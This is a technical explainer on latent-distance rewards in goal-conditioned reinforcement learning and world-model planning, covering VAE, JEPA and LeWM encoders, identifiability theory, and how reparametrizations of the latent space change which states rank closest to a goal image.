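# Latent distances as rewards: what determines which states count as close to a goal

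## Rewards that measure distance in a learned space

A latent-distance reward is a training signal for an agent, such as a robot controller, whose goal is given as a picture of the desired outcome. A neural network turns that picture and the agent's current camera image into two lists of numbers, and the agent scores higher the closer together the two lists are. Researchers like such rewards because they don't have to write a scoring rule for every task. The drawback is that a training procedure, rather than a person, determines much of what counts as "close".

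Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent improves by trial and error. At each time step the environment is in some state, which here includes the positions and velocities of the arm and puck. The agent receives an observation of that state, here a camera image, and picks an action. Its rule for picking actions is its policy. After each action the agent receives a reward, which is a single number, and learning adjusts the policy to maximize the average total of future rewards. Later rewards usually count for less. With a discount γ between 0 and 1, the total is r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, so at γ = 0.99 a reward that comes a hundred steps later counts for a little over a third as much.

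The designer specifies the goal through the reward, and the learning algorithm has no other information about it. A policy that collects high reward without moving the puck is therefore a good policy by the algorithm's standard.

In the goal-conditioned version of the problem, the policy and the reward both take a goal g as an extra input, so one policy can serve many tasks. An image is often the most convenient way for a user to specify the goal, for example a photograph of a puck in its target position. Much of this work also treats the current image as the full state, ignoring whatever the camera doesn't capture, so s and g below both stand for images.

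### Why not compare the pixels?

The simplest reward for reaching a goal image is the negative squared difference between the current image and the goal image, summed over all pixels. It needs no training and reaches its maximum, zero, exactly when the images match.

Pixel distance works poorly as a reward away from a perfect match. For example, when a fixed camera views a small black puck on a white table, pushing the puck closer to its goal position reduces the number of mismatched pixels only while the puck overlaps that position. Once they no longer overlap, the number equals the combined area of the two outlines, whether the puck is a centimetre further off or at the other end of the table, so the reward is flat over most of the table.

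When a robot arm fills much of the image, its movement changes more pixels than the puck's, so it has more effect on the measured distance. *Know Thyself* (2021), a paper on robot control from images, reports that the planner usually picks actions that match the robot's position in the goal image and ignores the objects. *Few-Shot Goal Inference for Visuomotor Learning and Planning* (2018) shows a planner moving the arm to where it was in an example of success without completing the task.

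Sakib, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Planning with Latent World Models via Graph Anchors*, measured the imbalance by placing the arm and the object independently in nine simulated tasks from Meta-World, a robot manipulation benchmark. In raw pixels, shifting only the hand by 5 cm produced a penalty 6.3 to 35 times as large as leaving only the object off target by its success threshold. An agent that minimises this penalty will give up the task to correct its hand position. The learned encoders in the same test mostly showed a milder form of the same bias, so replacing pixels with the output of a neural network does not necessarily remove it.

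### The latent-distance reward

Still, replacing the pixels is the standard remedy. An encoder e, a neural network, maps each image to a latent, a vector much shorter than the image. The reward compares latents:

r(s, g) = −d(e(s), e(g))

Here d is a distance, usually Euclidean. A planner, which searches for good actions instead of learning a policy, minimizes d without the minus sign. The designer chooses the goal image and the formula for d directly, but the encoder is learned, often before anyone has chosen a goal. Three kinds of training are common.

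An autoencoder pairs the encoder with a decoder, a network that maps a latent back to an image, and training adjusts both until the decoded image resembles the original. The latent is too small to hold everything, so the encoder keeps whatever lowers the reconstruction error most, and a small object contributes little to that error. A variational autoencoder (VAE) adds noise and a prior. For each image x its encoder outputs a Gaussian distribution q(z|x), with a mean and a variance for every latent coordinate, and training maximises

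E[log p(x|z)] − β · KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)).

The expectation on the left measures how well the decoder reconstructs x from a latent z sampled from q. The KL divergence, a measure of how much one distribution differs from another, penalises encodings that differ from the prior p(z), normally a Gaussian with mean zero and variance one in every coordinate. The number β sets the weight of this penalty relative to the reconstruction term.

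Contrastive learning trains an encoder without a decoder. The designer chooses which observations count as positive pairs, such as two crops of one photograph or two frames from the same stretch of video. Training mixes each observation's true partner with false ones from elsewhere in the data, and adjusts the encoder so that the true pair gets a higher score than the false pairs. The score is computed from the two latents and is typically their inner product. A common loss converts the scores into probabilities and minimises the negative log probability of the true partner. The false pairs keep the latents apart, because an encoder that mapped every image to one point would score all the candidates alike.

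A joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) learns by predicting latents rather than pixels. In the version used for control, an encoder maps each image to a latent, and a second network, the predictor, predicts the next latent from the current one and an action. Without a safeguard, this objective has a useless solution called collapse, in which the encoder maps every image to the same vector and the prediction is always right. JEPA methods differ mainly in how they prevent collapse. DINO-WM, for instance, freezes an encoder that others had trained on a large collection of images, and trains only the predictor. PLDM trains the encoder too, and adds penalties for latents that vary too little or whose coordinates are correlated.

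### Reinforcement learning with imagined goals

*Visual Reinforcement Learning with Imagined Goals* (Nair, Pong and colleagues, 2018) introduced RIG, an influential early method that uses this reward to train robot arms from camera images alone. RIG first collects images with a random policy, 10,000 for most of the simulated tasks, and trains a VAE on them. The agent then practises by sampling latents from the VAE's prior as goals and learning a policy that brings the latent of the current image closer to each one. The agent trains on these imagined goals, so the user doesn't have to photograph thousands of real ones. At test time the user supplies one goal image, which the encoder turns into a latent.

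That left the choice of d. Nair and colleagues first considered a Mahalanobis distance, which divides the squared difference in each coordinate by a variance before adding up:

d(z, z_g) = √( Σᵢ (zᵢ − z_g,ᵢ)² / σᵢ² )

Taking the σᵢ² from the VAE's own encoder gives the reward a pleasant reading. The encoder outputs a Gaussian for the current image, and an agent that shrinks this distance is making the goal latent more probable under that Gaussian. (Strictly, the log-probability also contains a term in the variances themselves, which can change from state to state, so the two agree exactly only where the variances are constant.)

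They then dropped the weights and used plain Euclidean distance because it worked better. In a simulated task where an arm pushes a puck, they changed only the reward. Euclidean latent distance performed much better than the Mahalanobis version and led to faster learning than pixel error. They suspected, but did not test, that the Mahalanobis version did worse because some encoder variances are tiny. If σᵢ is 0.01, the squared difference in that coordinate is multiplied by 10,000, which makes the rewards enormous.

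On a real robot arm, the finished method left the puck 4.5 cm from its goal on average, compared with 14.9 cm for a baseline that used pixel distance as its reward. The baseline also learned its policy directly from pixels, so the gap cannot be attributed to the reward alone.

So the distance with a probabilistic justification performed worse than Euclidean distance, which has none. Performance was judged by how far the puck ended up from its target, measured with true positions that the agent never had. Euclidean distance counts one unit along any VAE coordinate the same as one unit along any other, though nothing in the VAE's objective justifies this.

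### LeWorldModel

The same reward is now common as a planning cost for world models, networks that predict the consequences of actions. DINO-WM, PLDM, V-JEPA 2 (a large model trained on video) and LeWorldModel (LeWM) all plan by minimising some distance to the latent of a goal image. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) introduced LeWM in *LeWorldModel* as a JEPA small enough to train on a single graphics processor in a few hours.

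LeWM's encoder is a vision transformer with about 5 million parameters. It maps a frame of 224 by 224 pixels, some 150,000 numbers, to a latent of 192. The predictor, a transformer of about 10 million parameters, takes a short history of latents and actions and outputs the next latent. Both train together on recorded episodes that contain images and actions but no rewards. The loss has two terms:

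L = ‖ẑₜ₊₁ − zₜ₊₁‖² + λ · SIGReg(Z)

The squared error compares the predicted latent ẑₜ₊₁ with the encoder's latent for the actual next frame. SIGReg prevents collapse by pushing the distribution of latents towards a Gaussian with the same variance in every direction. It projects the latents onto 1,024 random directions and measures how far the values along each direction depart from a standard Gaussian. This is enough in principle, because a distribution must be a standard Gaussian if all its one-dimensional projections are. The weight λ is 0.1.

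LeWM uses goals only after training. Given a current image and a goal image, it encodes both and searches for the action sequence whose predicted final latent ẑ_H has the smallest squared distance to the goal latent, ‖ẑ_H − z_g‖². The goal affects the search only through this distance, and squaring it doesn't change which sequence is best. The search uses the cross-entropy method, which samples 300 action sequences from a Gaussian, rolls each one forward through the predictor, refits the Gaussian to the 30 that end closest to the goal latent, and samples again, for up to 30 rounds on one task and 10 on the others. A plan covers five blocks of five actions, or 25 steps in the environment. The agent carries it out, takes a new image and plans again.

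Maes and colleagues tested LeWM on four simulated tasks. In PushT, the agent pushes a T-shaped block into a target pose. In OGBench-Cube, a robot arm picks up a cube and places it somewhere else. In Reacher, an arm with two joints has to match a target configuration. In TwoRoom, the simplest task, a red dot has to get from one room to another through a single door in the dividing wall. The TwoRoom recordings are 10,000 episodes from a noisy scripted policy that heads for the door and then for the target. At test time, the goal image comes from 25 steps later in the same recorded episode, and the agent has 50 steps to get there.

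TwoRoom is useful for studying distances because two numbers describe its whole state and the correct distance, the length of the shortest path, is easy to compute. Two positions on opposite sides of the wall can be close together on the screen but far apart by the shortest path, which has to go through the door.

LeWM did worse here than PLDM and DINO-WM, although it beat both on PushT. A linear readout of the latent recovers the dot's position with a correlation of 0.996, so missing information does not explain the result. Two later papers on the same task, *Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold* (You, Tao and colleagues, 2026) and *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (Singh, 2026), attribute failures on distant goals mainly to the latent distance, which stops rising as the true distance grows.

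### When the data do not settle the latents

RIG and LeWM both read a distance off the coordinates that training happened to produce. Whether those coordinates could have come out differently is a question about identifiability. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, give the standard definition. A statistical model assigns to each setting θ of its parameters a probability distribution P_θ over possible observations. The model is identifiable if

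P_θ₁ = P_θ₂ implies θ₁ = θ₂,

that is, if no two settings predict exactly the same data.

A simulated coin shows how a model's parameters can be impossible to recover from data. A program draws a hidden number from a Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and reports heads if the number is above zero. The chance of heads depends only on the ratio μ/σ, so μ = 1 and σ = 1 produce the same coin as μ = 10 and σ = 10. Neither more tosses nor a better fitting method can tell the two settings apart, because the ambiguity is in the model. All the settings that yield the same distribution form an equivalence class. If a known family of transformations relates every member of the class to every other, the model is identifiable up to that family. For the coin, the family is multiplying μ and σ by the same positive number.

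Probabilistic principal component analysis (probabilistic PCA) is the classic case with latents. It assumes that each observation x is a linear function of a latent z plus noise:

x = Wz + ε, with z ~ N(0, I) and ε ~ N(0, σ²I).

So x, centred at zero, is Gaussian with covariance WWᵀ + σ²I. Replacing W with WR, where R is a rotation, doesn't change this distribution, because RRᵀ = I and therefore (WR)(WR)ᵀ = WWᵀ. *On the Consistency of Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Probabilistic Principal Component Analysis* (2023) therefore includes an arbitrary rotation in its formula for the best-fitting W. The latents rotate along with W, and *Rotation Invariant Householder Parameterization for Bayesian PCA* (2019) points out that the model's predictions stay the same but the individual latent coordinates have no fixed meaning.

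The data do not determine how the latents are rotated. This does not affect a Euclidean latent-distance reward, because rotations preserve Euclidean distance, but it can change which states are closer to the goal under other distances. For example, suppose the goal is at (0, 0), state A is at (1, 0), state B is at (0, 1.5), and the distance d counts the first coordinate double. A is then at distance 2 and B at 1.5, so B is closer. If the latents are rotated by a quarter turn and d stays the same, A is at distance 1 and B at 3, so A is closer.

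Deep models have far more freedom than probabilistic PCA in how they arrange their latents. In *Identifying metric structures of deep latent variable models*, Syrota, Zainchkovskyy and colleagues (2025) trained the same kind of model twice from scratch on one set of gene-activity measurements. Both runs found similar clusters of cells, but the Euclidean distances between the clusters differed considerably between the runs. For a network like LeWM, whose loss is not a probability of the images, the corresponding question is which changes to the latents leave the loss unchanged.

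For example, suppose a puck slides along a rail, and a plain autoencoder with a single latent number encodes its position in centimetres from the goal. State A, with the puck 3 cm to the left, has latent −3, and state B, with the puck 4 cm to the right, has latent 4, so A has the higher reward. A second autoencoder doubles every negative latent, and its decoder halves negative latents before drawing the image. It reconstructs every image as well as the first, but it places A at −6 and B at 4, so B has the higher reward. The goal image, distance formula, training data and reconstruction error are the same in both cases, so they don't determine which autoencoder defines the reward the designer meant.

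## Transformations that leave the training objective unchanged

On the rail, the second decoder undid the change in its encoder, and the same move works for any invertible change of latents. Take an encoder e, a decoder D and an invertible map h from the latent space to itself. Apply h after encoding and its inverse h⁻¹ before decoding, and every image x comes out as before:

D(h⁻¹(h(e(x)))) = D(e(x)).

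A change of this kind is a reparametrization, and it leaves the reconstruction error the same on any data set.

For a plain autoencoder, the only limit on h is that the two networks must be able to represent the altered encoder and decoder, which is a weak limit if the networks are flexible. When latents have at least two coordinates, a smooth invertible map can carry any finite set of distinct points to any other set of the same size. So given a goal image and a hundred other images, all with different latents, for any ranking of the hundred by closeness to the goal, some autoencoder produces that ranking and reconstructs exactly as well as the original.

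An invertible map doesn't change whether two images share a latent. Syrota and colleagues point out that this makes a trivial distance identifiable, one that is 0 for identical latents and 1 for different ones. A reward based on this distance doesn't depend on the training run, but it is the same in every state except the goal, so it can't guide the agent there.

### Maps that preserve a Gaussian

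As a probability model, a VAE generates an image by drawing a latent z from a standard Gaussian prior, decoding it with a function f and adding noise. A transformation h of the latent space leaves the training objective unchanged only if it preserves this Gaussian distribution, since otherwise the altered model would generate a different distribution of images.

On the rail, this condition rules out transformations that change the distances between latents. A continuous invertible map of a line either keeps the order of points or reverses it, and the only such maps that preserve a standard Gaussian are z → z and z → −z, which both leave distances unchanged. Doubling the negative latents is ruled out because it makes the distribution asymmetric.

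With two or more latents, a great deal of freedom remains. Xi and Bloem-Reddy (2022), in *Indeterminacy in Generative Models*, describe it exactly. Suppose two models with decoders f_a and f_b generate the same distribution of images. An indeterminacy transformation is a map that turns the latents of the first model into those of the second. Xi and Bloem-Reddy show that it must equal f_b⁻¹∘f_a almost everywhere: decode with the first model, then run the second decoder backwards. If the designer allows a set F of decoders and a set P of latent distributions, the indeterminacy transformations of the model are

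A(F) ∩ A(P).

A(F) contains every map f_b⁻¹∘f_a, where f_a and f_b are allowed decoders. A(P) contains every map that turns one allowed latent distribution into another, or into itself. The theorem assumes that each decoder sends different latents to different outputs and that all decoders cover the same set of outputs.

In probabilistic PCA, the prior is a single Gaussian and the decoder is linear, so rotations and reflections are the only latent transformations that preserve the prior and can be undone by the decoder. A deep VAE has the same prior but allows almost any decoder, so nearly every map that preserves the Gaussian leaves the training objective unchanged.

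These maps include much more than rotations. Hauberg (2018), in *Only Bayes should learn a manifold*, describes a "swirling" transformation that rotates each point by an angle that depends on its distance from the origin. Hauberg's angle is sin(π‖z‖), but π‖z‖ makes the arithmetic easier:

g(z) = R(π‖z‖) z,

where R(θ) is a rotation of the plane by the angle θ. Every circle around the origin turns within itself, and outer circles turn further than inner ones. In polar coordinates, g sends (r, φ) to (r, φ + πr), which has Jacobian determinant 1, so g neither stretches nor shrinks areas. The density of a standard Gaussian depends only on r, which g doesn't change. So g(z) has the same Gaussian distribution as z.

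Suppose the goal is at (1, 0), state A at (2, 0) and state B at (0, 1). A is at distance 1 from the goal and B at √2 ≈ 1.41, so A has the higher reward. Applying g rotates the goal and B, which are both at radius 1, by half a turn to (−1, 0) and (0, −1). It rotates A, which is at radius 2, by a full turn back to (2, 0). A is now at distance 3 from the goal and B is still at √2, so B has the higher reward. A much weaker swirl also reverses the order. If the rotation angle is tπ‖z‖, the squared distance between A and the goal is 5 − 4cos(πt), while B's stays at 2, and A's passes B's at t ≈ 0.23.

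The decoder f∘g⁻¹ compensates for the swirl, so the two models assign the same probability to every image. Hauberg concludes that distances in a VAE's latent space are "effectively arbitrary". This conclusion holds for the likelihood, which is the probability the model assigns to the data. In practice, however, a VAE minimises a loss that is only a bound on the likelihood, and the swirl does change that loss.

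### Changes that a predictor can absorb

A JEPA has no decoder, but its predictor can play the same part. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Social-JEPA*, give the argument for linear changes. Let p be the predictor, x the current observation and x′ the next. Replace the encoder e by Ae, where A is any invertible matrix, and replace p(z) by A p(A⁻¹z). The new prediction error is

A p(A⁻¹A e(x)) − A e(x′) = A [p(e(x)) − e(x′)],

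which is A times the old one. If the old error is zero, the new one is zero too, whatever A is. Suppose A triples the second coordinate and the goal is at the origin. A state at (0, 1) moves to (0, 3), and a state at (2, 0) stays where it was and becomes the nearer of the two. At zero error A needn't even be linear: with any invertible h, the encoder h∘e and the predictor h∘p∘h⁻¹ also predict perfectly, provided that the predictor network can represent the second of these.

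Zhang and colleagues also trained JEPAs separately on different views of the same scenes and found that a linear map translated well from one model's latents to the other's. However, they compared distances after applying this map, so a good score does not rule out a large disagreement between the original distances.

Real predictors make errors, so the loss depends on which matrix A is applied to the latents. A rotation or reflection preserves the length of every error vector, so it doesn't change the loss. Halving all the latents quarters the loss but moves them towards collapse, so the usual safeguards against collapse also fix the scale. Whitening and LeWM's Gaussian penalty both push the latents' covariance matrix towards the identity I. Applying A to latents with covariance I changes their covariance to AAᵀ, which equals I only if A is a rotation or reflection.

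*DSReg* (2026) points out that no criterion based only on the distribution of Gaussian latents can detect a rotation, and treats this as a defect. A model may predict well even if each latent mixes an object's position with the lighting, but a controller that can change only one latent then cannot move the object without changing the lighting. This mixing does not affect a Euclidean reward, because rotations preserve distances.

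The swirl also preserves the Gaussian, so only the prediction error can rule it out. Suppose the next latent contains a little unpredictable noise, equal in every direction. The swirl shears this noise, because it turns a small difference in radius into a difference in angle too. This multiplies the mean squared error at radius r by 1 + π²r²/2, which averages to about 11 over a two-dimensional Gaussian. A swirled JEPA would therefore have a clearly higher loss. In a deterministic simulator, there is no such noise if the latent captures the full state. Both versions can then predict perfectly, so the swirl leaves the loss unchanged.

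For one simple whitened objective, a short calculation shows when only rotations and reflections remain. Let training minimise the average squared difference between the latents of neighbouring frames x and x′, subject to whitening. With k latent coordinates e₁, …, e_k,

E‖e(x) − e(x′)‖² = 2k − 2 Σᵢ E[eᵢ(x) eᵢ(x′)],

so training looks for k uncorrelated features of the image whose values correlate most strongly between neighbouring frames. If pairs of frames are equally likely in either order, one can list the possible features by this correlation, λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ λ₃ and so on, and the first k of them minimise the loss. So does any rotation of them. Nothing else does, provided that λ_k is strictly larger than λ_{k+1}, a condition known as a spectral gap. If k is 2 and the correlations are 0.99, 0.95 and 0.95, the first and second features cost exactly as much as the first and third, although the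 two pairs can place quite different states close together.

*Beyond Gaussian Worlds* (2026) describes a related guarantee for JEPAs with a Gaussian target, but it holds only when the world's true latents are also Gaussian. Contrastive losses that score pairs by an inner product are also unchanged by certain linear transformations of the latents.

### What each objective leaves fixed

In the table below, a transformation preserves neighbourhoods if states whose latents converge to the goal's latent still do so after the transformation. Such a transformation can change which of several states is nearest to the goal in latent space, as the swirl did.

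| Objective | Changes that cost nothing | Identity of states | Neighbourhoods | Straight lines | Ratios of distance | Distances |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain autoencoder | Continuous invertible maps that the decoder can undo | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Likelihood with a Gaussian prior, two or more latents | Continuous invertible maps that preserve the Gaussian | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
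| JEPA at zero prediction error, linear changes only | Invertible linear maps | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only along parallel lines | No |
| Whitened objective with a spectral gap | Rotations and reflections | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A linear map stretches parallel segments by the same factor, so a state halfway between two others stays halfway. But it can stretch segments in different directions by different factors. The states a latent-distance reward compares usually lie in different directions from the goal, so the map can change which one counts as closer.

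### The impossibility theorems

Statisticians encountered this problem before deep learning researchers did, in nonlinear independent component analysis (ICA). ICA tries to recover statistically independent hidden causes s from observations x = f(s), where f is unknown. *Nonlinear independent component analysis* (Hyvarinen and Pajunen, 1999) proved that there are always infinitely many solutions if f is unrestricted.

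The idea goes back to a construction Georges Darmois published in the early 1950s. If the data are people's heights and weights, the first latent can be a person's height percentile, and the second the person's weight percentile among people of the same height. At every height the second latent is spread evenly from 0 to 1, so it is independent of the first. The two latents also determine height and weight, so they qualify as independent causes of the data. Starting with the weight percentile and then taking the height percentile among people of the same weight gives another independent pair. Hyvärinen and colleagues explain that one can also start from other functions of height and weight, and that each choice leads to another such pair.

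In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018), Locatello, Bauer and colleagues extended the result to deep learning. A representation is disentangled if each latent tracks one factor of the scene, such as an object's colour or position. Locatello and colleagues proved that for any prior with two or more independent latents, infinitely many invertible maps preserve the prior but make every new latent depend on every old one. One such map, given in *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* (2022), converts the latents to a standard Gaussian, rotates them and converts them back. It is therefore impossible to tell from the images alone whether a method has found the original latents or the mixed ones. Locatello and colleagues conclude that unsupervised disentanglement is impossible without assumptions about both the model and the data,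 though they add that real data may have structure that suitable assumptions can exploit.

These theorems concern individual latent variables, but a latent-distance reward depends on the distances between latent points. With a Gaussian prior, a rotation is enough to prove the disentanglement result, but it preserves Euclidean distances. Showing that these distances are also undetermined requires a map that changes them, such as the swirl.

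Even perfect disentanglement would not determine the distances. In *Who Guards the Guardians?*, Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026) describe recovery of the underlying variables up to reordering and rescaling as the strongest form that theory can guarantee. In their example, an electrical circuit has temperature T, resistance R, current I and voltage V, and an encoder that outputs (2T, −R, 0.5I, 3V) has recovered all four. But nobody chose these scale factors, and they make a one-volt difference count six times as much as a one-ampere difference in the encoder's Euclidean distance.

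### Extra structure that restores identifiability

Xi and Bloem-Reddy's theorem suggests two remedies, which are to restrict the latent distribution or the decoder. Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019), in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, take the first. Their model, iVAE, assumes that each image comes with a second observed variable u, such as a class label or a time index, and that the distribution of the latents depends on u. Given u, the latents are independent and each follows a distribution from an exponential family, a broad class that includes the Gaussians. A change of latents now has to fit every value of u at once. If u varies the distributions in enough different ways, any two solutions z and z* satisfy

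T*(z*) = A T(z) + c,

where T and T* apply fixed functions to each coordinate separately, A is an invertible matrix and c a constant vector. Under further conditions A only reorders the coordinates. What then remains is a separate transformation of each latent, which Khemakhem and colleagues say "may be inconsequential in many applications".

A latent-distance reward is not one of those applications. Doubling every negative latent, which reversed the ranking on the rail, is such a transformation of a single coordinate.

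The same limit applies to time series. If each hidden component evolves independently of the others, its value now must also be independent of their values at every other moment, which adds many constraints to those from a single image. Hyvärinen and colleagues report a proof that components with enough dependence over time are identifiable up to an increasing or decreasing function of each, so the change on the rail is still possible.

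One special case of iVAE does better on distances but worse on disentanglement. In this case, u shifts only the means of the latents, which are always Gaussian with variance one. T is then the identity, so any two solutions are related by a linear map. That map must be a rotation or reflection because both solutions have unit variance in every direction. The individual latents therefore remain mixed, but all Euclidean distances between latent vectors are determined.

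Xi and Bloem-Reddy remove the ambiguity by fixing the latent distributions for enough values of u, either before fitting the decoder or partway through training. They prove that, under mild conditions, the identity is then the only transformation that leaves the training objective unchanged, so every latent distance is uniquely determined. They leave open how to choose the distributions. If they are taken from an early stage of training, a run with another random seed may produce different ones.

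Other results restrict the decoder. *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2026) proves identifiability for decoders in which, roughly, different latents change the image in perpendicular directions. The proof assumes that the latents are independent and that at most one is Gaussian, which excludes the standard VAE prior.

Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning*, restrict how much the decoder distorts lengths. Suppose it stretches or compresses small distances by a factor of at most 1 + L. Then two autoencoders that reach the same optimal reconstruction have the same latents up to a rotation, reflection or translation, which all preserve distances, with an error of at most a constant times √(2L + L²). This bound is zero when L is zero, but it shrinks slowly as L decreases, and at L = 0.01 the square root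 is still 0.14. Such a decoder also ties latent distances to pixel differences, at least for small changes.

Nelson and colleagues distinguish two properties that are often both called "identifiable". A representation is statistically identifiable if separate training runs agree on it, and structurally identifiable if it also matches the hidden variables that generated the data. A latent-distance reward could be statistically identifiable and still rank states in a way that its designer did not want.

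### What training selects among equal likelihoods

All the results on Gaussian priors above concern which models give the data the same probability. Other parts of the training procedure can still make one of these models a more likely outcome than another.

In a VAE, much of the preference for some rotations of the latents over others comes from how the encoder approximates the posterior, the model's distribution over the latents that could have produced a given image. The encoder uses a Gaussian with a diagonal covariance matrix, which means that errors in different latents are uncorrelated. With β = 1, the VAE's loss is the negative log-likelihood plus the KL divergence from this approximation to the true posterior. Rotating the latents leaves the negative log-likelihood unchanged but can make the approximation worse, which increases the KL divergence.

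The linear case shows how. Allen (2024), in *Disentanglement as Identifiable Pushforward Factorisation*, starts from the posterior covariance of probabilistic PCA at its best fit,

Σ = σ² Rᵀ Λ⁻¹ R,

where R is the arbitrary rotation and Λ a diagonal matrix with the largest variances of the data. If those variances all differ, Σ is diagonal only when R does no more than reorder the axes and flip their signs. For example, let the posterior variances be 0.1 and 0.4 along the two axes. After a rotation by 45 degrees the errors in the two latents are correlated, and the best diagonal approximation misses the true posterior by a KL divergence of 0.22. The likelihood is the same as before, yet the VAE's loss is 0.22 higher for every image.

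Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2018), in *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)*, give a similar explanation for the nonlinear case. Rotating the latent space doesn't change the loss as long as the encoder's covariance can rotate too. Forcing the covariance to be diagonal favours decoders in which different latents move the output in locally perpendicular directions. The title says "by accident" because people probably made the covariance diagonal to simplify the computation.

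The same mechanism penalises the swirl, which turns a round posterior into a slanted ellipse that a diagonal Gaussian fits badly. Hauberg's swirled VAE therefore has the same likelihood as the original but a worse training loss. For Euclidean distances, this penalty matters more than the choice of rotation, which leaves them unchanged. Rotation does affect the Mahalanobis distance that RIG dropped, because that distance takes its axes from the diagonal covariance.

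Weight decay, a routine penalty on the squared size of a network's weights, also selects among solutions. In a linear autoencoder with one latent, the encoder can multiply by a and the decoder by 1/a. The reconstruction is the same for every a, but the penalty is proportional to a² + 1/a², which is 2 at a = 1 and about 100 at a = 10. *Loss Landscapes of Regularized Linear Autoencoders* (2019) shows that with more latents the penalty reduces the freedom from all invertible linear maps to rotations and reflections. These preserve Euclidean distances, so weight decay fixes every Euclidean distance in the latent space, although most designers choose it for other reasons. *Regularized linear autoencoders recover the principal components, eventually* (2020) reports that only reflections remain if the penalty differs from latent to latent.

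The solution a model reaches depends on the optimiser as well as the loss, because the optimiser starts from random weights and stops at one solution among many. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), a follow-up by Locatello's group, allows that some models may naturally converge to the disentangled solution, but the group's experiments give little reason to rely on this. Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven data sets with 50 random seeds for each setting. The seed and the hyperparameters seemed to matter more for disentanglement than the choice of method, and they found no way to pick out the good models without labels for the true factors.

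## When a different latent distance leads to different behaviour

The swirl moved state A further from the goal than state B, but it left the goal at distance zero. Every reparametrization keeps it there, and because it is invertible, every state with a different latent stays at a distance above zero. Suppose an agent's score depends only on its final state, and the agent can reach the goal and searches perfectly. It will then end at the goal whichever of these distances it uses, so it doesn't matter that training left the distances undetermined.

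LeWM comes close to this case. *Supervise What Decides Success* (2026) notes that planners of this kind rank plans only by the final latent distance. LeWM's test goals come from recorded episodes and lie exactly one plan's length away, so if the simulator is deterministic, replaying the recorded actions reaches the goal exactly.

### Goals that no candidate reaches

If the agent cannot reach the goal, it has to choose between states at positive distances, and a reparametrization can change which of them is closest. For example, if an obstacle on the rail blocks the goal, the puck may be able to stop only at A, 3 cm to the left of the goal, or at B, 4 cm to the right. The agent chooses A under the first autoencoder and B under the second, which doubles negative latents and so puts A farther away than B. *Anisotropic Representations Improve Planning in JEPA World Models* (Kang, Oh and colleagues,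 2026) proves that for some unreachable goals a latent planner keeps choosing a worse outcome even as its prediction error vanishes. Rotations still don't change the agent's choice, and *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (2026) proves that recovering the true variables up to a rotation is enough for optimal planning.

A search that misses the goal has a similar effect, because the planner must then choose between near misses. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?*, examined these choices in DINO-WM and JEPA-WM, a related model with the same frozen image encoder. In 144 test episodes per task, they carried out the action sequences the planner had considered and recorded which ones passed the task's success test. In PointMaze, a ball has to reach a marked region of a maze. After a small search with JEPA-WM, at least one of the final candidates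 succeeded in 90.3% of episodes, but the candidate with the smallest latent distance succeeded in only 56.2%.

Some of these errors come from the predictor rather than the distance. To separate the two causes, Zhang and Li also ranked the candidates by the latents of the images they actually led to. They measured normalised regret, which is 0 for a planner that always picks the best candidate and averages 1 for one that picks at random. On PointMaze, using the real images lowered regret from 0.61 to 0.06, so the distance ranked outcomes well there. On PushT, regret fell only from 0.58 to 0.53, so better predictions would barely have helped.

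More search partly makes up for this. When the planner used 30 rounds of 300 samples instead of 5 rounds of 64, a single PushT plan succeeded in 67.4% of episodes instead of 12.5%. With the larger search, the top-ranked candidate in the last round did no better than a random one from that round, which supports the objection for the final choice. But the same distance had also guided the search in all the earlier rounds, and in 31% of episodes none of the final candidates succeeded.

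### Short planning horizons

A planner that looks only a few steps ahead has a goal beyond its reach at most of its decisions, even if it could get there in the long run. Wu, Fan and Zhang (2026), in *Order-Consistent Latent Geometry for Reliable Short-Horizon Planning in World Models*, show that such a planner can back away from the goal although its predictions are exact. Their example has several corridors that meet at one junction, each of them a straight line in latent space. The agent is at distance r from the junction in one corridor and the goal is at distance b in another. If c is the cosine of the angle between the corridors, the squared latent distance from the agent to the goal is

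r² + b² − 2rbc.

Its derivative with respect to r is 2(r − bc). If the angle is acute and r is less than bc, each step towards the junction therefore increases the latent distance, although the only route to the goal leads through the junction. At 60 degrees and b = 1, the agent moves to r = 0.5 and stays there unless it can look about 0.63 ahead, far enough past the junction to see the latent distance fall below its current value.

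Wu and colleagues tested two encodings of a world with six corridors. The first spreads the corridors evenly over a plane, 60 degrees apart. The second points them in both directions along three perpendicular axes, so that no two form an acute angle. A planner that looked one grid step (0.05) ahead succeeded in 60% of trials with the first encoding and 100% with the second. The failures were the trips between neighbouring corridors, which make up two fifths of all trips. Looking 0.30 ahead raised success with the first encoding to 79.6%. Adding a third coordinate, always zero, to the first encoding made no difference, so the second encoding did better because of its angles and not its extra dimension.

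In both encodings, only the goal is at distance zero. The grid has a finite number of states, so a plain autoencoder with three latents could learn either one with the same reconstruction error.

### Success thresholds and merged states

Some methods replace the graded reward with a threshold ε:

r(s, g) = 1 if ‖e(s) − e(g)‖ < ε, and 0 otherwise.

*Wish You Were Here* (Davchev, Sushkov and colleagues, 2021) uses this reward to help train simulated robot arms on tasks such as plugging in an audio jack. All states within a latent distance ε of the goal now earn the same reward, so the encoder determines which states those are. On the rail with ε = 5, a puck 3 cm to the left of the goal is a success under the first autoencoder, which gives it the latent −3. It is a failure under the second, which gives it the latent −6, although a puck 4 cm to the right is still a success.

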